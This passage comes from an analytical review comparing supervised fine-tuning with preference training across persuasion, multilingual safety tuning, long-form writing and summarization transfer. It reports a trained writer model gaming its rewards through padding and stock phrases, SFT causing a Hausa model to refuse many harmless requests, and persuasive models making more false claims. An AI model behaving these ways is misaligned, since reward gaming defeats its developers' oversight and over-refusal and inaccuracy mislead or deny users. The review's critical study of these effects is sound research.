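The reward model was trained on the same noisy outcomes, but it learned what predicts success across tens of thousands of conversations, where the luck of individual listeners largely averages out. Its advantage over SFT may therefore come as much from better filtering as from the use of bad examples. Fine-tuning Llama on the replies that the reward model picked, which is called rejection sampling, would have given imitation the same filter. The study didn't include this test, so its results show only that imitation failed with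 one way of choosing examples.

The models may also have been writing in much the same way already. By the published counts, about three quarters of the conversations eligible for SFT were with GPT-4o and a tenth were with Llama 405B. GPT-4o was only about a point more persuasive than Llama 405B, so Llama 405B had little to learn from it.

The 8B model had more room to improve. GPT-4o led it by 2.6 points, and the selection rule left out its own conversations because they weren't persuasive enough. Without the reward model, SFT added 0.79 points to the 8B model and 0.17 to the 405B model, as one would expect if imitation helps only when the examples are better than the model. But the 8B figure has a standard error of about half a point, so this is only weak evidence. Even if the gain is real, it closed less than a third of the gap with GPT-4o.

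### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive models succeed mainly by supplying a lot of information. They had GPT-4o pick out every checkable statement in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The instruction to present facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight, scoring 2.29 points above the plain instruction. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain one. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

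The reward model also increased the number of claims per conversation, but only by 1.15, and SFT increased it by only 0.42. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the reward model's effect on persuasion. That rate may not apply exactly, because it comes from comparing instructions, which also change other things about a conversation. The reward model may have selected claims that were more relevant to the participant. Still, information density explains why some instructions and models persuade more than others better than it explains why selection beat SFT.

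A second version of GPT-4o, with web search, rated the accuracy of each claim. Its ratings correlated strongly with the fact-checkers' (0.84). It judged 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
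| SFT, Llama | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The instruction to present evidence also reduced accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. A statistical model predicted which combinations of model, instruction and training would be most persuasive. In conversations using those combinations, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

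False claims don't seem to persuade people more. When the researchers told Llama 405B to invent evidence wherever that would help, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, less persuasive (−0.73 points, p = 0.16). A more natural explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can reliably get right.

Unlike the other methods in the table, SFT improved accuracy without reducing persuasion. Most of the conversations it imitated came from GPT-4o, whose August 2024 version made fewer false claims than the small Llama. But the SFT models were also never instructed to present evidence, which may also have reduced their errors. A developer who wants a persuasive and accurate model might still prefer SFT, because the reward model added only about two points of persuasion for the 405B model.

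### Debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of information more directly, comparing recent models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use the evidence-based strategy that had worked best in the earlier study. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

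The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater typed 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

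The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, so accuracy doesn't appear to add to persuasiveness. Whether participants felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Readers had similarly favoured short arguments despite their fallacies.

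But the number of claims can't fully explain the results, because the AI with human limits made 12 per conversation and only tied with coached debaters, who made between four and five. Coaching had raised the debaters' count by about 1.6, or 54%. Limiting the AI's messages also cut explanation, examples and rebuttals, so the experiment shows that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write, but not exactly which part of the writing matters.

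The AI models needed no persuasion training to average about 14 points above the control group in the experiments with debaters. The Llama models with a reward model averaged 9 to 10 points above control. The issues and participants differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a strong model with a good instruction is clearly a hard baseline for SFT or preference training to beat.

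### Outside a paid survey

Participants in both projects were paid to hold a political conversation, which few people seek out in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least willing to finish. In the 2026 experiments on attitudes, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

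The effects also fade. A month after the earlier study's first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

There is some evidence that the persuasion affects people's behavior as well as their answers on a scale. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

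These problems may affect the ranking of training methods less than the size of the effects, because paying people to take part should inflate the results for both SFT and the reward model. But the reward model learned only from people who had a reason to keep reading. If it favours dense replies that a casual user would stop reading after two lines, some of its lead over SFT would disappear outside the survey.

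## Fluency in several languages

The models in the persuasion experiments could already write English, so training mainly had to change what they wrote. A model that barely knows a language has to learn both how to write it and which of several possible replies to give. SFT should help it learn to write the language, but DPO may not, because the difference between two texts in the same language may contain little information about how to write it. A study of Hausa seems to confirm this, but its DPO results are so odd that they may have another cause.

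### Refusals in Hausa

Hausa is a West African language with more than 200 million speakers, but models have had little Hausa text to train on. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. They took 10,000 prompts from an English safety dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and translated the prompts and responses with Google Translate. People then corrected 3,000 of the examples, and the other 7,000 were left uncorrected.

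This gave four trained versions: SFT on the corrected examples, SFT on all 10,000, and DPO on top of each. Google's Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. It rated the quality of each reply as high, medium or low, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in the quality score below.

| | Replies to harmful requests rated high or medium | Quality score for those replies | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
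|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.8% | 0.021 | 9.6% |
| SFT, corrected examples | 32% | 0.238 | 40.5% |
| SFT then DPO, corrected examples | 5–6% | 0.023 | 11.0% |
| SFT, all examples | 45% | 0.350 | 24.5% |
| SFT then DPO, all examples | 5–6% | 0.036 | 11.0% |

After DPO, the quality scores fell almost to the untuned model's level, losing 99% of SFT's gain with the corrected examples and 95% with all the examples. Gemini also considered coherence, tone and whether the reply addressed the request, so the score doesn't measure fluency alone.

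Lemofouet and colleagues credit DPO with teaching the model when to refuse, but it seems likelier that DPO undid the habit of refusing that SFT had created. They cite a drop in wrongful refusals from 40.5% to 11%, but the untuned model wrongly refused only 9.6%. The preference pairs were also all about harmful subjects, so they contained no examples of how to treat a harmless request. Helpfulness scores on harmless requests fit this explanation too. They were 25.6% for the untuned model, 18.0% after SFT on the corrected examples, and 25.5% after DPO.

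In one published example, the untuned model and both DPO models answered in Chinese when asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet). The SFT models answered in Hausa, but incorrectly. One described an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and high in quality. In another example, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a DPO model's reply as nearly identical to the untuned model's.

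Gemini classed every version's replies to harmful requests as safe, including the untuned model's, but many of these replies weren't refusals. For example, the untuned model responded to a question about shoplifting by describing the shop. The perfect safety score meant very little because a model that can hardly write Hausa can't give useful criminal advice in it.

### How the language drops out of the DPO loss

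Lemofouet and colleagues explain the low quality by DPO's relative objective, which gives the model no direct incentive to write fluent Hausa. A little algebra makes this more precise. Let L be the language of a response. The response's probability is then the probability that the model replies in that language, times the probability of this particular reply among all its replies in that language:

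$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(L \mid x)\; \pi(y \mid x, L)$$

The change in log-probability, Δ, therefore splits into two parts. If both texts in a pair are in Hausa, the first part is the same for both and cancels:

$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \Delta(y_w \mid L) - \Delta(y_l \mid L)$$

If the chance that the model replies in Hausa falls from 90% to 10% while the relative odds of different Hausa replies stay the same, the DPO loss doesn't change, but the SFT loss on the chosen text rises by 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. The same reasoning applies to a shift from fluent to clumsy Hausa if the two texts in each pair are equally fluent. They probably were in this dataset, since the same software translated both.

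This explains why DPO would fail to improve a model's Hausa, but not why the model would lose the Hausa it had just learned. Likelihood displacement could have made Hausa replies in general less probable, but it would be a strange coincidence if that returned the model to nearly the same sentences it wrote before SFT.

A more mundane possibility is that Lemofouet and colleagues accidentally tested DPO's adapter without SFT's. Because they trained adapters and left the original parameters unchanged, this mistake would produce results much like the untuned model's. This is only a guess, but scoring the model again at the very start of DPO training, when it should match the SFT version, would settle it.

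Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples improved SFT considerably but barely helped DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues say that these pairs contained two safe responses, so they offered little contrast to learn from. SFT could still learn vocabulary and phrasing from them, despite the rougher translation.

### Replies to hate speech in four languages

In a second study, the model started with a better command of most of the languages. Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, trained Llama 3 to write counter-speech, short replies that contradict a hateful message without being abusive. They did this for a contest that Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) describe in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025*. The organisers provided 596 examples in each of English, Basque, Italian and Spanish.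 Each example had a hateful message, five background sentences and a reply based on those sentences. An annotator wrote the replies in English, and people corrected the machine translations into the other languages.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran SFT on the human replies and then DPO, again using the human replies as the chosen texts. The rejected texts were written by GPT-4o to support the hateful message. The two texts in a pair therefore differed mainly in which side they took, and a model trained on counter-speech would already have opposed the hateful message.

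Wadhwa and colleagues write that they trained the model in English only, but Bonaldi and colleagues list all four languages. Bonaldi and colleagues' account seems right, because Wadhwa and colleagues report about 1,500 training examples and the English set had only 396.

Only AI models judged the results. JudgeLM compared every entry with every other on 100 test messages in each language and gave a point for each win. For Basque, the organisers trained a different model to do this. The table gives the total points, with the share of comparisons won in brackets.

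| | SFT | SFT then DPO | Human replies | Increase in length after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 (34%) | 1,191.0 (43%) | 1,175.5 (42%) | 41% |
| Basque | 1,107.5 (43%) | 1,145.0 (44%) | 1,534.5 (59%) | 19% |
| Italian | 830.0 (36%) | 1,004.0 (44%) | 929.5 (40%) | 27% |
| Spanish | 894.5 (39%) | 873.0 (38%) | 899.0 (39%) | 25% |

DPO improved results by about eight percentage points in English and Italian. The changes in Basque and Spanish are too small to mean much with 100 test messages. Wadhwa and colleagues state that the DPO model did best on every metric, but in their table it scores below its SFT starting point in Spanish. They also tried DPO on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, saw signs that the model got worse, and left it out of the contest.

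Some of the gain may come from length. The judge generally preferred long replies, and the highest-ranked entries came from models that weren't fine-tuned for the task and wrote replies about twice as long as the human ones. The best of these won 90% of its comparisons in English. But DPO also made the Spanish replies a quarter longer without improving their score, so extra length alone wasn't enough.

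The study does not score fluency separately, unlike the ChangeMyView study of English arguments. It reports how closely each reply matched the human one, and DPO improved this in every language except Spanish. But a model can get a close match by copying the background sentences. Bonaldi and colleagues found that replies with the closest match were often unnatural and disjointed for this reason. One of the published DPO replies begins "Successful integration will also come down to", with nothing before it for "also" to refer to.

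### Native speakers rate Norwegian

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, had people rate fluency on its own. They worked in Norwegian Bokmål with an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They first taught it to answer requests through brief SFT on 1,000 English conversations, then trained it further in two ways.

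One version was trained with SFT on English replies that software had translated into Norwegian. The other was trained with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. It wrote eight replies to each prompt, an AI judge scored them out of ten for overall quality, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones. This second method is preference training on a model's own text, but it is not DPO.

Five native speakers compared the two versions' replies to 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore accuracy and completeness. Counting ties as half a win, the reinforcement learning version won 67.5% of the comparisons. The judge, Mistral Nemo, wrote much worse Norwegian than the model it was training and lost to it in 91.8% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven other judges and found almost no relation between a judge's fluency and that of the model trained with it.

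SFT made the model's Norwegian slightly worse because the translations contained phrases that no native speaker would use. An automatic fluency score, which agreed with native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time, fell as SFT went on but stayed stable during reinforcement learning. The damage also depended on the translation software, with scores ranging from 68.2% after SFT on the worst translations to 85.7% after SFT on the best.

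In Hausa, SFT on machine translations had improved the model. The results probably differed because the Hausa model could barely write the language, so even clumsy translations helped, while the Norwegian model already wrote better than the translations.

### Whether DPO needs a fluent model

These studies suggest that a model should learn the language, from ordinary text or through SFT, before preference training. Preference training improved replies in English and Italian and preserved fluency in Norwegian. In Hausa, where SFT had only begun to teach the language, the model ended up no better than it started.

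The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks. The Hausa result may be a technical error, and the Norwegian study didn't use DPO. The counter-speech results also don't follow fluency closely. Llama 3 presumably knows Spanish much better than Basque, yet DPO made no clear difference in either language.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether DPO can make a model fluent without SFT, which would show the reading to be wrong. They trained models to tutor English speakers in ten African languages, including Hausa. They describe SFT as a prerequisite for DPO, but in one run reported in their additional results, DPO alone did better than SFT. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, Llama 3 8B scored 25.5 without training, 28.5 after SFT, 29.6 after DPO alone and 30.0 after both. For Hausa, DPO alone scored higher than the combination, 29.9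 to 29.6.

This doesn't refute the reading, though. The tutors explained things mostly in English, which Llama already wrote well, so overlap with a reference answer is weak evidence of how well they write Hausa. When Belay and colleagues used a different model to write the rejected answers, DPO alone lowered the score to 21.3. With the larger Gemma 3 12B, SFT alone scored 34.0 and DPO alone scored 28.1.

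The pairs may matter more than the order of training. In the algebra above, fluency drops out only if both texts are equally fluent. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) describes DPO on pairs of natural text and text that the researchers had deliberately made less natural. In experiments covering English, French and Chinese, the trained models' vocabulary and grammar became more natural. DPO can therefore improve fluency when fluency is the difference between the chosen and rejected texts.

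Those languages have plenty of training text, so the models only had to refine what they knew. A harder test would be to train an untuned model with DPO on pairs of Hausa replies with the same content, one fluent and one clumsy, and have native speakers compare its writing with that of a model trained with SFT on the fluent replies alone. If DPO did as well as SFT, a model wouldn't need to be fluent before DPO could help.

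## Stories and other long texts

A story can be fluent in every sentence and still contradict its own plot. SFT does little to prevent this because its loss weights every token equally, and in a 5,000-token story perhaps a few dozen tokens depend on something that happened 3,000 words earlier. Preference training has a plausible advantage because a reader who compares two whole stories can notice the contradiction. In the one experiment where people directly compared the two approaches for coherence, a preference method clearly beat SFT, though ordinary DPO has a weaker record on long texts.

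### One label for thousands of words

A preference label on a long text doesn't reveal which passage made it better. If the chosen text consists of passages s₁ to s_K, DPO's upward push on it is a sum over the passages:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, s_{<k})$$

DPO's gradient applies the same weight to every token in the chosen text. If a chosen story has nine good chapters and an ending that contradicts the first chapter, DPO reinforces the ending along with the rest.

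The label is weak evidence about the quality of each passage. Suppose the quality of each passage is independent and follows the same normal distribution, and the judge always picks the text with the higher total. In texts of four passages, a given passage in the chosen text is better than its counterpart in the rejected text 67% of the time. In texts of 20 passages, this falls to 57%. The errors average out over many pairs, but long texts need many more pairs than short ones.

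Such pairs also take a lot of work to produce. Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, considered DPO infeasible for long texts because annotators would have to check each section against the instructions while also considering coherence and informativeness. Just checking whether one long text met its instructions took their annotators 20 to 25 minutes.

### Corrupting the instruction instead of the text

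Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each text with two instructions. They collected 20,000 human-written texts, including fan fiction, books and web pages, cut them to between 2,048 and 5,024 words, and used half for training. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction that could have produced each text, with about ten constraints on content and style. It then altered the constraints so that the text no longer met them. For example, "end with a reconciliation" might become "end with a funeral".

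They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with SFT and, separately, with a method they call I-ORPO, which adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_l)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1 - P_\theta}$$

Here x_w is the correct instruction and x_l is the corrupted one. The second term falls as the text becomes more probable under the correct instruction relative to the corrupted one. Unlike DPO, the method needs neither a rejected text nor a reference model.

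The SFT model's texts averaged about 4,800 tokens and the I-ORPO model's about 5,100. Two human readers preferred I-ORPO for coherence 72% of the time, for informativeness 73% and for readability 67%. The two models followed instructions about equally well, fully meeting 67% and 68% of the constraints. Readers complained that the SFT texts repeated ideas, had confusing plots and often lacked a proper conclusion. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) also gives examples of stories that became less coherent after SFT.

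Surprisingly, I-ORPO improved coherence but not how well the model followed instructions, even though its comparison trains the model to follow instructions and never contrasts a coherent text with an incoherent one. This may be partly because readers judged how well each text integrated a particular constraint with the rest of the text, rather than whether the whole story held together. Training also differed in that I-ORPO used one constraint per instruction, while SFT used a varying number. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, because the human evaluations covered only about 30 prompts.

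Pham and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could replace the readers. The judges rated whether a text met a constraint fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of the human majority 39% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24%. Those models are old now, but GPT-4o produced most of the scores in the next two studies.

### DPO after SFT on long texts

In 2024, chatbots rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced this limit to SFT. Models fine-tuned only on examples of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

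In one study, after more SFT on long examples, a model with 9 billion parameters could write more than 10,000 words. The examples were 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, written by GPT-4o. It planned each text paragraph by paragraph, then wrote the paragraphs in order, with access to everything it had written so far. When it wrote each paragraph without seeing the others, its coherence score fell from 93.3 to 88.5 out of 100.

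Bai and colleagues then applied DPO. They had the SFT model write four responses to each prompt and scored each response, partly on length. The highest-scoring response became the preferred text, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected text. This gave about 4,000 long-form pairs, which they mixed with 50,000 ordinary chat pairs.

On 120 test prompts, DPO raised the score for matching the requested length from 78.6 to 82.6, and the quality score assigned by GPT-4o from 82.3 to 85.4. But the quality score averages six criteria, and Bai and colleagues don't report coherence separately for the models with and without DPO. Quality fell from 83.5 to 83.1 on the 60 English prompts, so the overall gain came entirely from the 60 Chinese ones, where the averages imply a rise from about 81 to 88. Human judges preferred the DPO model's texts 58% of the time, which could be chance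 if they compared one pair per prompt.

Length may be part of DPO's difficulty, because DPO did better in a controlled test on a task that doesn't call for long texts. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) trained a model to help people reframe how they explain events in their lives. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's coherence score, as rated by an AI judge, from 4.73 to 4.54, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 4.82.

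### Preferences one passage at a time

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single label with a label for each passage. It started from two models already trained with SFT on the *LongWriter* data. At each step, the model wrote four candidates for the next passage, each up to 2,048 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B scored them. The highest-scoring candidate that didn't contradict a stored list of earlier facts became the chosen passage, and another became the rejected one. If the chosen passage scored 2.5 or less out of five, the model rewrote it using the larger model's suggestions.

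Both passages in a pair continue the same text, so the method uses the ordinary DPO loss and treats everything written so far as part of the prompt. The innovation is in the pairs, which differ only in the passage being judged, so each label applies only to that passage.

The table gives GPT-4o's scores for English texts of more than 4,000 words, with a separate score for matching the requested length.

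| | Coherence | Breadth and depth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 84.5 | 59.5 | 80.8 |
| Llama 8B, SFT then ordinary DPO | 77.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 8B, SFT then stepwise DPO | 85.4 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 83.3 | 68.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT then ordinary DPO | 83.3 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT then stepwise DPO | 83.3 | 83.3 | 71.1 |

Ordinary DPO made the texts richer in content but no more coherent, and it made Llama's less coherent. Stepwise DPO avoided that loss, but its texts were barely more coherent than SFT's for Llama and no more coherent for Qwen.

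Even the loss is uncertain. The scores look like averages over only 12 prompts. If so, the gap between Llama's two DPO versions amounts to four texts scoring one point higher on a five-point scale. Llama's SFT results for length and overall quality match those published in *LongWriter* to the last digit, so Ping and colleagues probably copied them instead of testing the model again. The six quality scores for Qwen with ordinary DPO don't average to the reported figure, so one of them may be a misprint.

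The stepwise models did better with human judges than with GPT-4o. Three annotators compared texts for consistency of theme, logic and facts, and preferred the stepwise models to the SFT models in 61.7% of comparisons and the SFT models in 21.6%. They didn't compare stepwise with ordinary DPO, so we can't tell whether the steps were responsible for the preference.

In a test without the rewriting, the steps appeared to contribute little to quality. Averaged over all lengths, Llama's quality score was 85.7 with ordinary DPO, 86.3 with stepwise pairs alone and 88.2 when the model also rewrote weak passages. Qwen's scores were 85.1, 85.1 and 88.4. Most of the gain therefore came from improving the preferred passages in the training pairs, as one would expect from Pan and colleagues' work on DPO data.

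Reinforcement learning provides better evidence for training on passages. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write multi-chapter reports, rewarding either the whole document or each paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each paragraph on coherence with the preceding text, fit with the outline and relevance. With the same algorithm and a similar budget, paragraph rewards gave consistently better results, and they raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84.

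Xu and colleagues also tried scoring the paragraphs separately and then rewarding each one with the total score. This did worse, even with more samples to reduce noise, so the advantage seems to come from rewarding each paragraph for its own quality. The same Gemini model produced both the rewards and the final scores, but a Qwen judge ranked the methods in the same order.

Judging passages of fiction separately can undervalue details that matter later. If a dull detail in chapter one makes the ending of chapter ten satisfying, a judge who scores chapter one before the ending exists can't give the detail credit for it. Labeling the whole story can give the detail some credit, even if only a little.

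### Reinforcement learning in place of SFT

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B without SFT, using reinforcement learning on responses of up to 14,000 tokens. One reward came from a model trained on human preferences between texts, and two others covered length and format, with a penalty for repetition. In most versions, the model also learned to write out its thinking before the text.

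The table compares these models with SFT on the *LongWriter* examples. In one benchmark, an AI critic gives marks out of ten. The other uses Elo ratings calculated from an AI judge's comparisons. A lead of 257 Elo points corresponds to winning about 81% of the time.

| | WritingBench (1 to 10) | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no thinking | 8.04 | 668 |
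| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| SFT after extra pretraining | not reported | 971 |
| Reinforcement learning with thinking, after extra pretraining | 8.69 | 1,447 |

When the model did not think before writing, reinforcement learning did worse than SFT on both benchmarks, so its advantage depended on planning. Bai and colleagues had tried to teach planning with SFT by putting an outline from GPT-4o before each training text, but quality fell slightly. A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning favours plans that lead to better texts, while SFT trains the model to imitate all plans equally.

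None of these numbers measures coherence separately. The Arena-Write judge's instructions list relevance, writing quality, creativity, detail and tone, but not whether a plot makes sense. Qwen2.5-72B was both the judge and the starting point for the reward model, so the judge and the reward model probably share some preferences. Human annotators liked the finished model's texts, but they compared them with texts from other companies' models rather than from the SFT version.

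Wu and colleagues report that the model exploited its rewards. It used stock openings such as "Early morning...", repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, and added impressive but unnecessary words. One of their showcase texts, a 400-word ghost story written for a prompt that required "clear logic", contradicts itself. The narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by a mother humming lullabies, but a paragraph later the mother is said to have died giving birth to the narrator.

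More recent work tries to catch such errors during writing. *R2-Write* (2026) trained a model to reflect on its drafts and revise them. It reports better results than *LongWriter* and *LongWriter-Zero*, and a further gain from rewarding intermediate steps. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) keeps a record of the story so far, without changing the model's weights. In the ghost story, a record of the mother's death would probably help more than any change to the training loss.

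### Learning one author's voice

The strongest result for SFT in creative writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, along with 20 sample excerpts from each author.

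Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained the copy to reproduce the excerpt from its description. The training data excluded the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

The 28 writers (who never judged their own work) and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of choices that went to AI, with the published odds ratio in brackets. The odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so a value above 1 favours AI. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

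| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, writing quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Expert readers, faithfulness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, faithfulness to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both style and quality. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 20 more authors. But when each author is considered separately, fine-tuning raised AI's share of choices on style for 29 of 30 authors and on quality for 24. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports from interviews that the expert writers became less confident in their own taste when they learned they had preferred AI writing.

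On ChangeMyView, fine-tuning on successful comments seemed to make GPT-4o less persuasive. The novels probably worked better because they were clearly better than the model's own writing, at least in the experts' judgment. Fine-tuning on the novels removed many of the model's clichés, and the share of excerpts that a leading AI detector identified as machine-written fell from 97% to 3%.

Matching an author's voice also suited SFT, which learns by imitation. The voice shows in nearly every sentence, so even a short excerpt gives SFT hundreds of tokens to learn from, and the author's complete works define the target better than any set of preference judgments could. A few books were enough, since the size of the training set made no visible difference to readers' preferences.

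Chakrabarty and colleagues deliberately cut the books into excerpts that made sense on their own, so the models never saw how an author prepares an event chapters in advance. They kept the test short partly because they thought the models of the time couldn't sustain a plot over thousands of words. A model trained this way could therefore write a convincing page in Rushdie's style without being able to write the next chapter.

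## Transfer from one domain to another

Training on one kind of text may not improve a model's writing of other kinds. The new text can differ in topic, as when Mouchel and colleagues moved to Debatepedia and DPO's small advantage in reasoning disappeared. It can also differ in genre, as when a model trained on forum posts has to summarize news articles. Sometimes only the audience changes. The models that Arnesen and colleagues trained to argue without an opponent convinced one AI judge more often, but that improvement did not reliably predict how they did with another judge. People may react differently from both judges.

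The most detailed comparison of SFT and DPO across domains tests a change of genre. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They conclude that DPO transfers poorly, yet in their main experiment DPO raised the win rate on news by 22 percentage points over SFT alone. Training on a stronger model's news summaries helped even more, and with those summaries SFT did about as well as DPO.

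### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested KTO, PPO, odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO, on which I-ORPO is based) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several outputs for one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

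GPT-5-nano compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, in random order. The table gives Llama's win rates after training on Reddit alone. The last column is the generalization gap, which is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate.

| | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO without SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
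| SFT then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Adding DPO after SFT made the gap larger, but it also made the news summaries much better. Both can happen because the change in the gap depends only on the difference between two gains:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{after}} - \text{gap}_{\text{before}} = \text{gain}_{\text{Reddit}} - \text{gain}_{\text{news}}$$

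DPO raised the win rate by 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 points on news, so the gap between the two grew by 8.3 points. Nearly three quarters of the improvement carried over to news. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the difficulty of improving a win rate that is already high, DPO gained 1.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on news, so half of the improvement carried over. DPO is the better choice for a developer who needs news summaries, despite its larger gap, because it improved the news results on both scales.

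Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Untuned Llama's win rate was already 29.0 points lower on news than on Reddit, perhaps because the human news summaries were harder to beat or because the model's output didn't match their usual style. SFT and DPO together added 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so the gap grew by only 2.8 points.

PPO's negative gap is just as misleading. It overstates how well PPO transferred, because the gap is negative partly as a result of PPO doing worse on Reddit than SFT alone, despite training on Reddit preferences. On news, PPO's win rate was only 1.6 points higher than DPO's.

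### Measuring gains in both domains

A better measure would reward improvement in both domains. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *METIS-SPECS*, proposed one that combines the gains over the untuned model in the training domain (ID, for in-distribution) and in new domains (OOD, for out-of-distribution):

$$\Gamma = \frac{(1 + b^2)\, G_{\text{ID}}\, G_{\text{OOD}}}{b^2\, G_{\text{ID}} + G_{\text{OOD}}}$$

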